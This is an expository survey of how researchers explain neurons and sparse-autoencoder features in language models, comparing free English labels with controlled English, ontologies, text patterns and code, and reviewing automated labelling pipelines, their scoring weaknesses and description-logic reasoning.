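# Formal Concept Languages for Explaining the Internals of AI Models

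## What is an explanation of a model's internals, and what makes one formal?

A formal concept language describes concepts with a fixed grammar and, ideally, a fixed rule for what each expression covers. Several research groups have proposed such languages for explaining what the parts inside a trained neural network do. Most explanations of these parts are short phrases in ordinary English, such as "days of the week" or "legal clauses". The formal alternatives include restricted English, logical formulas, text patterns and computer code.

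A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and transforms those lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Models need explanations because engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of weights that determine each step, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability studies these internal computations rather than only the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and asks whether knowing how models work makes them safer. In this field, an explanation is a claim about which inputs activate one part of the model or how that part affects the output.

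### The parts that researchers explain

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A neuron is one of these numbers in the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes each token position separately. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as firing when its value is positive. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has the machine-written label "days of the week". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that in tests this neuron fired in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but failed to fire on "Thursday" and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

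Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Researchers therefore often explain features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, in practice a fixed combination of many neurons, that tends to stand for one concept. One example, from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that it fires on pictures of the bridge and on mentions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

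Nobody can see a feature by looking at the raw numbers, so researchers train a second, smaller network to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation list *h*, encodes it as a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, and decodes *z* back into an approximation of *h*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D* is the decoder. The squared error keeps the copy close to the original, while the penalty with weight λ pushes most feature strengths to zero. A public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, which Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, used, turns each layer's lists of 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features, of which only a few are active at any token.

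A transcoder is built much like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so its features describe the computation the block performs and not just its activations at one point. Researchers at Anthropic trained a transcoder that spans layers and used it to replace every feed-forward block in an 18-layer model. According to Barez and colleagues, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts. It can be made to match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only by copying the original's attention patterns and normalisation values and adding back the remaining error. An explanation of a transcoder feature therefore describes the replacement model, and applies to the original only as far as the two agree. Sparse autoencoders have a related weakness. Barez and colleagues note that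 two training runs that differ only in random seed often share fewer than half of their features.

Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of one over the tokens it can draw on and copies information from them in proportion to their weights. For instance, a previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one.

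A circuit is a set of units and the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. A previous-token head has already recorded at C's position that B came before C. At the second B, an induction head uses this record to find C's position and raises the model's estimate that C comes next. Neither head could do this alone, so a label for each head is not enough to explain the circuit.

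### How researchers write and score explanations

Large models have too many units for people to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps, which most later work also follows. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these steps with a real feature.

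1. Collect the inputs that activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues ran their models over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. The passages for their example included "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".
2. Have a language model write a description. The pipeline shows it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. For the example feature the answer was prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".
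3. Have a judge model score the description. The judge receives the description and a fresh mix of passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. In the variant called detection it judges whole passages. In fuzzing it judges whether the marked words are the right ones.

Bills and colleagues had used a more demanding third step, in which the judge predicts how strongly the unit fires on every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no test suits sparse features better, because a typical feature is inactive in more than 99.99 per cent of contexts, so the main thing to know about it is whether it fires at all.

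Describing a million features this way costs about $200, by their estimate, but the results depend on choices that have little to do with the unit. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow, while those based on examples from the whole range of strengths can be too broad. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that the judge is an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect either a good description or the judge's skill at spotting patterns.

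### Interventions

All of these scores concern when a unit fires, which can be a poor guide to what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. Researchers find such effects by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its value to zero or its average. If a behaviour disappears, the unit was necessary for it. Steering turns the value up or down instead. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude's replies centred on the bridge.

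An interchange intervention is more exact, because the new value comes from another input. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a neuron that supposedly represents years. The researcher first runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's value, then runs it on "The year after 2023 is" but replaces the neuron's value with the recorded one. If the model gets the year from this neuron, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may still correlate with years, but the model does not use it for this task.

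A replacement test swaps a unit's real value on every input for the value that the explanation predicts. The explanation must therefore produce a value. A program can do this directly, but an English phrase needs a language model to interpret it first.

### A fixed grammar is not yet a fixed meaning

The word "formal" conflates two properties of a language, fixed grammar and fixed meaning. A language has a fixed grammar if a program can decide which strings of symbols are legal expressions. It has a fixed meaning if a rule determines, for every legal expression and every input, whether the expression covers that input.

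Huang and colleagues give a precise version of the second idea. They treat the meaning of an explanation *E* as a set of strings, ⟦*E*⟧. To claim that *E* explains a neuron *a* is then to claim that, for every string *q* in a test set,

*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* ∈ ⟦*E*⟧.

The formula is exact, but it depends on a set that English does not define precisely. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", the researchers had to decide for themselves that 2000 and 2003 count. The set also contains phrases like "the year before 2002", and so many others that they tested only a finite sample. They consider restricting explanations to a less ambiguous fragment of English, but note that people would then need training to read them. They conclude that an existing formalism with a rigorous interpretation, such as a programming language, may be the better choice.

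A language can have a formal grammar without a formal meaning. Boggust and colleagues designed semantic regexes, a language that describes features by combining a few kinds of component. For example, `[:field color:]` covers words such as "red" and "blue". A parser can confirm that the expression is legal, but whether "rust" counts as a colour is up to the person or model that applies it. Even `[:symbol fruit:]`, which stands for an exact string, leaves open whether "Fruit" matches. The grammar does not determine what a description covers, but it does let a program count the description's components or detect when two features have identical descriptions.

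A basic term gets its meaning from grounding, the procedure that decides whether the term applies to a given input. The procedure can give definite answers and still leave it unclear exactly what the term covers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) explains attention heads with short Python programs that predict a head's attention weights from the text alone. The programs may call standard language-processing libraries. A program that uses such a library to find the verbs in a sentence gets the same answer every time it runs, but "verb" then means whatever the library labels as a verb, mistakes included.

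### One feature in five forms

One feature that Boggust and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small fires on clock times followed by "p.m." Although the feature is very simple, its description differs considerably from one explanation language to another.

The feature's machine-written description in free English was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". Boggust and colleagues gave AI practitioners descriptions like this and asked for phrases that would activate the feature. One participant took this one to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m." The problem is partly the word "specifically", which could limit the description to p.m. times or merely introduce them as a typical example.

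Controlled English allows only certain words and sentence patterns, often so that a program can translate each sentence into logic. A version for this feature might be:

> If a clock-time immediately precedes the string "p.m." then the feature is active.

The sentence has only one reading, which gives no information about texts without "p.m.". Ruling those texts out requires a second sentence that swaps the "if" and "then" parts. "Clock-time" is also still just an entry in a word list, which may or may not include "half past seven".

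An ontology is a vocabulary of classes and relations with axioms that a program can reason over, usually written in a description logic, which builds classes out of simpler ones. The corresponding class could be:

```
PmTime ≡ ClockTime and (immediatelyPrecedes some PmMarker)
```

A reasoner can derive from this definition that every PmTime is a ClockTime. If another axiom makes clock times a kind of time expression, it can also derive that every PmTime is a time expression. It needs no text to do this, because the definition does not specify how to identify these classes in text. A program therefore cannot use the definition alone to recognise "7:30" in a sentence as a ClockTime. That requires a separate grounding procedure, and connecting the class to the feature requires a further statement.

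The semantic regex is a text pattern:

```
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]
```

Every participant who worked from this pattern included "p.m." in their phrases. The pattern shows this crucial string explicitly and fixes the order. It doesn't specify whether expressions like "noon" count as times or whether "P.M." is also acceptable.

A short Python program can close both gaps:

```python
import re

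def fires(text):
    pattern = r"\b(1[0-2]|[1-9])(:[0-5][0-9])? p\.m\."
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

The program returns true for "at 7:30 p.m." and false for "seven p.m.", "7 P.M." and "7pm", and nobody has to interpret it. But the programmer had to decide all those cases, perhaps without checking how the feature behaves on any of them. The program would be just as definite if those decisions were wrong, so its definiteness doesn't show whether it matches the feature.

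None of the five versions gives the strength of the activation, the exact token on which it peaks, or the feature's effect on the output. Strength can matter. In the same study, a feature for days of the week responded only slightly to "Monday" on its own and more strongly to a day inside a full sentence. The pattern `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write single words, and the wordier English description worked better for this feature.

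### Three tests for a formal language

Whether a formal language is worth the extra effort depends first on what a machine can check. Checking the grammar of the "p.m." pattern is trivial. Comparing the Python program with the feature's real activations on a million sentences is more informative, and proving that the two agree on every possible sentence would be far harder. An intervention instead tests whether the model uses the feature as the explanation implies.

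Another test of a language is whether its explanations combine, so that descriptions of a circuit's parts and their connections together predict what the circuit does. Suppose the "p.m." feature feeds a later feature that fires on announcements of evening events. Accurate descriptions of the two features alone would not determine how strongly the first drives the second, or what happens when a third feature interferes.

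A language may also lack terms for some of a model's features. Clock times are convenient because people already have a word for them and a rule for writing them. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not match any human category, which allows for features that no existing vocabulary names. A description in a fixed vocabulary can omit these features or label them with the nearest available term, and it would look as precise as a correct description.

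## What goes wrong when explanations are written in ordinary English?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the most successful of the English explanations that Bills and colleagues had published for neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 neurons, 0.6 per cent of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 when GPT-4 used them to predict activations. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these neurons at random and checked whether each one fires on the inputs its explanation covers. In a separate experiment on a much larger group of neurons, they intervened on activations to test whether the model uses the neurons as their explanations imply.

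### The observational test

An explanation can be read as a set of strings, and that set can include strings that don't activate the neuron or omit strings that do. The researchers looked for the first kind of error by asking GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and having it write a sentence around each. They looked for the second by searching a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and asking GPT-3.5 whether that text fits the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand. For explanations about spelling, they used a small program because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token.

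On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the strings its explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons, F1 fell to zero, so the explanations did contain information about their neurons. Higher GPT-4 scores did not indicate better explanations within this group, where they correlated at −0.1 with F1. However, the group only spans scores from 0.8 to 1, which leaves little room for a correlation.

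### How a half-wrong explanation gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how this can happen. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score rests on ten passages, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five drawn at random from the corpus. The five strong passages all contain "2000", so the explanation gives the right prediction for each of them. It gives a wrong one only for a passage containing "2001", and such a passage can enter the test only through the five random draws. If a fraction *p* of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

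1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*.

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", about 99.5 per cent of tests include no such passage. In those tests, the wrong explanation scores the same as the correct one, "year 2000".

The observational test reveals the error because it draws examples from the inputs that the explanation describes. The neuron doesn't fire on the half that contain "2001", so precision is 0.5. Recall is still perfect because the explanation covers everything that activates the neuron.

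A formal language can have the same problem. The text pattern `2000|2001` would do just as well on the same ten passages. But a formal language makes the problem easier to fix, because a program can list the strings that the pattern covers, whereas Huang and colleagues needed GPT-3.5 to generate examples and people to check them.

### The intervention test

For the interventions, the researchers picked a few concepts that recur in the explanations, such as numbers, verbs, locations and names of people. Together these cover about 80,000 neurons. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL solves reliably. In one verb task, the model continues "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". A location task is to name the capital of Canada.

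They then ran interchange interventions on 256 pairs of inputs per task, using growing shares of the neurons and starting with those whose explanations tied them to the concept with the highest scores. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons ranked by how selectively they fire on words for the concept.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random, so the explanations would usually have been no help in deciding which weights to edit. For numbers, the explanations did better than chance but still far worse than the ranking by activations.

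Ranking neurons by their activations worked much better on every task, so the model contains neurons that matter for these concepts, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them. But the effect was spread over many neurons. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. An explanation of one neuron could therefore hardly have passed this test, whatever language it was written in.

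### "Specifically" and "related to"

Huang and colleagues also argue that English is a poor medium for such explanations, whatever their error rates. Vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context make English expressive, because people can reuse a small stock of words and settle the exact meaning as they talk. When a lot depends on a phrase, they can ask the speaker what it was meant to include, but nobody can do that with GPT-4's labels.

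One of these labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". As in the "p.m." label, "specifically" may narrow the claim or only give a typical case, so if the neuron ignores question marks, nobody can tell whether the label is wrong. Every label of the form "*E*, specifically *E′*", where *E′* is a part of *E*, has this problem, because the wording doesn't determine whether the neuron should fire on the rest of *E*. The label "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is even harder to refute, since "mostly" allows exceptions without limiting their number.

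More than 30 per cent of the GPT-2 XL explanations contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", could mean words that begin with those two letters, or English negative prefixes in general, including "un" and "in". The two readings cover very different strings, so a test set built for one would be useless for the other.

Huang and colleagues lean towards a programming language because even a restricted form of English would take training to read. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, since a reader might learn a page of rules for controlled English much faster than Python. The paper does not test this with readers.

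### Better descriptions, still in English

Most later work kept explanations in English and improved the evidence and the tests. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two dominant scoring systems, OpenAI's original simulation method and EleutherAI's Delphi, which uses the detection test and open models to cut the cost roughly 150-fold. Paulo and colleagues, who developed Delphi's methods, also proposed scores that do not rely on a judge's verdict. One turns the description and the passages into vectors and checks whether the description lies closer to the activating passages than to the others. Another measures whether a language model predicts the activating passages better when given the description. A third scores descriptions of a feature's effects by turning the feature up while the model writes and measuring how much more likely the description becomes, given the resulting text.

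Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, changed what the descriptions are about. They argue that a description should cover both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. They generate output descriptions in two ways:

- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most.
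- TokenChange sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

In both cases a language model then summarises the tokens in English. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business and financial competition, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither fact explains much alone, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

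Their input test follows Huang and colleagues. A language model reads the description and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature is more active on average in the first five. This test draws examples from the description's own set, as the "2001" problem requires, but the pass mark is low. The description "year 2000 and 2001" would pass as long as one of the first five texts contained "2000".

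For the output test, the researchers turn up the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge model must pick which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. On one group of Gemma 2 2B features, descriptions based on activating inputs passed 49 per cent of the time and VocabProj descriptions 57 per cent. On the input test, for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating inputs passed 86 per cent of the time and VocabProj descriptions 71 per cent. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

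The researchers also compared input and output descriptions for 100 features whose descriptions had passed the tests. The two were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In 23 cases they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the output description was more general. A standard English label, based only on inputs, would therefore leave out something useful for many features. Output descriptions are also limited by the model's vocabulary, which may have no words for a feature that tracks a token's position in the text.

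*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write explanations using feedback from real activations, and scores the explanations with the same tests on inputs and outputs. PRISM, which Feldhus and Kopf include in their survey, gives several descriptions to a unit that responds to several concepts.

### Untrained models also get good scores

A high score should mean that an explanation has captured something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of these random models, had a language model explain the features, and scored the explanations with the fuzzing test. In many settings the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially for the largest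 model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input, and the scores dropped to near chance.

The likely reason is that text already consists of distinct, mostly rare words, and even a random network passes on some of that structure. A feature that fires on one word is easy to explain. For one feature in an untrained model, the active token in all three of the strongest examples was "trainers", which in one case meant running shoes. The machine-written explanation began "Nouns denoting people who train others, units or marks of measurement". A pattern matching only the word "trainers" would have fitted these examples better and made it obvious how simple the feature was.

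Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still respond to only one or a few. Because of this difference, the researchers don't rule out that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models. They conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show it.

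In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but forced the autoencoder's feature directions to stay close to random starting values. Explanations of its features still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An accurate explanation of a feature may therefore describe something that is not one of the model's own building blocks, and translating the explanation into logic or code would not fix that.

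In some test sets, the answers can also be guessed without reading the explanations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for feature explanations. The code that built these tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number used in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

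The original GPT-2 XL data have a similar weakness. Across 400 neurons, GPT-4's predicted activations correlated at 0.160 with the real ones, while a rule that predicted activity in the first five passages of each file reached 0.227, because the files list the strongest passages first. These shortcuts make a score's absolute value hard to interpret, but Chen did not find that they overturn published rankings. The explanations do contain information about the neurons. On new passages without the position cue, one commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

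### Is English to blame?

Defenders of English can argue that most of these failures came not from English but from badly chosen units and from labelling prompts too short to give the explainer enough information. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Huang and colleagues themselves. The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed were those without "on" in front of them. English can easily express that pattern, but GPT-4 did not find it. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words like "major" and "enormous". A label such as "the size of a change" would have covered both.

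Most of the other stray activations formed coherent concepts unrelated to the label, as we would expect if a single neuron helps represent several concepts. A formal explanation of such a neuron would also have to list all of those concepts.

A more direct reason not to blame ambiguity for the low precision and recall is that Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets before calculating the results. The figures of 0.64 and 0.50 therefore reflect errors on sentences where the explanation's meaning was clear enough to judge.

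Rewording explanations also has little effect on most scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the scoring process at a time and measured how consistently features scored relative to one another, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean mostly noise. When they paraphrased the explanations, agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for the detection and simulation tests. Drawing a different random sample of activating examples had a far larger effect, with agreement below 0.2 for both tests. Fuzzing was the exception, with agreement below 0.3 even after paraphrasing. High agreement after paraphrasing does not rule out ambiguity, because a paraphrase can carry over the ambiguity of the original, and a judge model may consistently read a word like "specifically" in a way a person would not.

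Some evidence suggests that the kind of description matters. In the study by Huang and colleagues, explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. They may have done better because conditions on spelling leave little to interpret, but neurons that respond to spelling may also be simpler. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to describe the same neurons in English and in a formal language, using the same examples, and score both descriptions with the same test.

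The argument about ambiguity doesn't depend on the result of such a comparison, because it is about how to tell when an explanation is wrong. Huang and colleagues could work out by hand what 300 explanations covered, but Paulo and colleagues' pipeline produces millions, far too many to work through by hand.

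## What do controlled natural languages and ontologies offer?

If nobody can work through millions of explanations by hand, a program has to do it, and the program needs a language whose sentences have definite logical consequences. Controlled natural languages and ontologies are two families of such languages. Both are much older than the attempt to explain neurons, and engineers and computer scientists designed them for other jobs, such as writing aircraft manuals and organising biological knowledge. Most of the evidence about their benefits and drawbacks therefore comes from those fields.

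### Restricted English

Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, defines a controlled natural language by four properties. It is based on exactly one natural language, and it restricts that language's words, grammar or meanings. Speakers of the base language can understand most of it without training. It is also deliberately designed, unlike the jargon that develops among specialists. The survey describes 100 such languages based on English, starting with Basic English in 1930, which has 850 root words.

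Some controlled natural languages help people understand each other, some make translation easier, and some express formal logic in readable sentences. Only the last group suits explanations that a machine should check. In 1971, the machinery maker Caterpillar introduced a controlled English for its service manuals, with rules such as "Avoid long and complicated sentences." It dropped the language in 1982, partly because nobody could enforce the rules. A program cannot enforce a rule like this one either, because the rule sets no maximum length.

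Kuhn places each language on four scales of five classes each. Ordinary English is at one end of every scale. Propositional logic, which only combines whole statements using words like "and" and "not", is at the other.

- Precision measures how far the text alone determines the meaning. In class 1 most sentences need context. In class 5 every text has exactly one meaning, and mathematics fixes what follows from it.
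- Expressiveness measures what the language can state. Class 2, which includes description logics, can make claims about every member of a class and about relations between things. Class 3 also requires general if-then rules and negation, as in first-order logic. Class 5 covers anything that people can tell each other.
- Naturalness runs from strings of symbols to whole texts that read like normal English.
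- Simplicity depends on the length of a complete definition of the language. Class 5 needs at most a page and class 3 more than ten, while for class 1 nobody can write a complete definition.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ASD Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
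| E2V | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The aerospace industry uses Simplified Technical English. Its roughly 60 rules forbid, for example, clusters of more than three nouns, but programs still cannot reliably interpret text that follows them. Attempto Controlled English (ACE), from the University of Zurich, can be translated automatically into first-order logic. E2V is a smaller research language whose 15 grammar rules still allow sentences such as "Every artist who employs a carpenter despises every beekeeper who admires him."

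Across the 100 languages, precision rises with simplicity (a rank correlation of 0.90) and falls with expressiveness (−0.66) and naturalness (−0.67). Kuhn considers a language with top scores on all four scales practically impossible. The precision scale leaves out grounding, the problem of connecting words to things in the world, because that problem affects English and logic alike. A language can therefore reach class 5 for precision even if nobody has decided whether "half past seven" is a clock-time.

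### From a sentence to a formula

Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2009), in *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*, show what the ACE parser produces for each kind of sentence. For "Every card is green" the output is, slightly simplified:

```
object(C, card, countable, na, eq, 1)
    =>  property(D, green, pos)
        predicate(E, be, C, D)
```

The first line introduces a single countable thing C that is a card. The arrow means "implies", and the lines after it introduce the property of being green and state that C has it. A variable that first appears before the arrow means "every", and any other variable means "some". The output is therefore equivalent to

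∀C [ object(C, card, …) → ∃D ∃E ( property(D, green, pos) ∧ predicate(E, be, C, D) ) ]

A logic textbook would write this more briefly as ∀x (Card(x) → Green(x)). ACE uses the longer form because that form needs only a handful of predicates, such as "object" and "property", whatever words the text contains. This makes it easier to write general axioms about these predicates.

ACE either bans ambiguous English constructions or gives them one fixed reading. The slides *Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2008) include the example "A customer inserts a card that is valid and has a code." In ACE, this means that the customer has the code. For the card to have the code, the writer has to repeat "that", as in "a card that is valid and that has a code". The parser also returns a paraphrase, so a careful writer can notice an unintended reading.

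The language models that write explanations of features were trained on ordinary English. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) rejects controlled English as an output format for a model's reasoning, arguing that any such language is in practice a formal language and that models may not follow its rules. This problem seems manageable for short explanations, because a parser can reject illegal sentences and software can force a model's output to fit a grammar. The sentence about the customer's code is a harder case, because it is legal and a parser would accept it even though a model might have used it for the other reading.

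ACE also has no built-in meanings for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The parser treats "unacceptable" as an adjective unrelated to "acceptable" until somebody adds the sentence "Everything that is not acceptable is unacceptable." Writing such sentences for a whole field amounts to building an ontology.

### Classes, relations and subsumption

Most ontologies rest on a description logic. Researchers once called these logics concept languages, because "concept" was their word for a class. A class stands for a set of things and a relation for a set of pairs. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, make this exact with an extension function, which assigns such a set to every expression. If Δ is the set of all things under discussion, E the extension function, C and D classes and r a relation, then in a modern notation:

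- E[C and D] = E[C] ∩ E[D]
- E[not C] = Δ \ E[C]
- E[r some C] = the things that stand in relation r to at least one member of E[C]
- E[r only C] = the things that stand in relation r to nothing outside E[C]

Class D subsumes class C if E[C] ⊆ E[D] for every choice of Δ and every extension function that satisfies the axioms. The axioms therefore rule out any C that is not a D, including one nobody has found. Two classes are equivalent if each subsumes the other, and a class is contradictory if its set is empty for every such Δ and extension function. A reasoner is a program that tests for subsumption, equivalence and contradiction.

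### Six axioms about cities

The following small ontology, invented for illustration, uses ⊑ for "is a kind of" and ≡ for "is equivalent to". Thing is the class that contains everything.

```
1. capitalOf some Thing         ⊑  City
2. capitalOf                    ⊑  inCountry
3. officialLanguage some Thing  ⊑  Country
4. City                         ⊑  not Country
5. French                       ⊑  RomanceLanguage
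6. FrancophoneCountry           ≡  Country and (officialLanguage some French)
```

In English, anything that is the capital of something is a city, and it lies in the country it is the capital of. Anything that has an official language is a country, and no city is a country. French, treated here as a class of language varieties, is a kind of Romance language. A Francophone country is a country that has French as an official language.

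Suppose a researcher describes three features of a language model with these classes:

```
A  ≡  City and (inCountry some (officialLanguage some RomanceLanguage))
B  ≡  capitalOf some FrancophoneCountry
C  ≡  City and (capitalOf some (officialLanguage some French))
```

These classes contain cities, but a feature fires on text, so each explanation means that the feature fires on text that mentions a member of the class.

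B is narrower than A. Every member of B is the capital of some Francophone country, so it is a city by axiom 1 and lies in that country by axiom 2. The country has French as an official language by axiom 6, and French is a Romance language by axiom 5. Every member of B therefore satisfies A's definition. The reverse does not hold, because Lyon can belong to A without being a capital.

B and C are equivalent, although their definitions look different. Every member of B is a city by axiom 1, and its country has French as an official language by axiom 6, so it belongs to C. Conversely, every member of C is the capital of something that has French as an official language. By axiom 3 that thing is a country, and by axiom 6 it is therefore a Francophone country, so the member belongs to B. A program that only compares the wording of descriptions, as is possible with semantic regexes, would not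 detect the equivalence.

A researcher can test these results. If the explanations of A and B are both correct, every text that activates B also activates A. A text that activates B but not A would show that at least one explanation or axiom is wrong. The equivalence of B and C suggests that they are duplicates, or that a more careful description would tell them apart.

Now consider a fourth description, "a city with French as an official language":

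```
D  ≡  City and (officialLanguage some French)
```

Axiom 3 implies that any member of D is a country, and axiom 4 implies that no city is a country. D is therefore contradictory, and a reasoner would report that no feature can fire on mentions of its members. But Brussels is a city, and French is one of its official languages. The mistake is in axiom 3, which leaves out the languages of cities and regions.

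Rector, Drummond and colleagues (2004) found in *OWL Pizzas* that this kind of axiom was one of the largest sources of error in more than a dozen courses on OWL, the Web Ontology Language. In one of their examples, an axiom implies that anything with a topping is a pizza. A reasoner then classifies a chocolate ice cream with a topping as a pizza, or finds a contradiction if the ontology states that no ice cream is a pizza. The cause is hard to find because it is not in the definition of the ice cream. A reasoner can detect that a description conflicts with the axioms, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which of them to change.

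### How a small addition makes reasoning intractable

The derivations about cities took a few lines each. If the language were slightly different, they might take longer than anyone can wait, and it is hard to predict which changes would cause this.

Brachman and Levesque compared two small languages. The simpler one has "and", "only" and a bare form of "some", as in "has some child". To decide whether one description subsumes another, a program can proceed as follows:

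1. Remove nested uses of "and", so that each description becomes a flat list of components.
2. Merge the "only" components that concern the same relation. "Children only rich" and "children only tall" become "children only (rich and tall)".
3. For each component of the broader description, look for a match in the narrower one. Class names and "some" components must match exactly. An "only" component matches one on the same relation if its class subsumes the other's class by this same procedure.

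The running time grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. The second language adds only one operator, which narrows a relation by the class of the things it leads to, for instance from "child" to "male child". But this is enough to make the matching in step 3 fail. For example, if a person's children are all rich and the person's rich children are all doctors, then all of the children must be doctors, yet neither component of the description implies this alone. A correct program has to consider combinations of components, and their number can grow very quickly.

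Brachman and Levesque proved that subsumption in the second language is co-NP-complete. This makes it as hard as deciding whether one formula of propositional logic implies another, and researchers strongly believe that no algorithm can do that quickly on every input. Subsumption in the simpler language stays tractable with other additions that look just as risky, namely minimum numbers and chains of relations, which together allow "a person with at least two grandchildren".

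Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that richer languages generally make correct reasoning harder. They explain that expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". With "or", for example, a researcher can record that a feature fires on either capitals or seats of government without knowing which, and a reasoner must then consider both cases. No algorithm can settle every question of what follows from what in full first-order logic. Any language that can express as much, including English, has the same problem, and English explanations avoid it only because nobody tries to compute what follows from them. Programs are no easier to reason about in general, because virtually all programming languages are undecidable too, as artint.info's *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing* notes.

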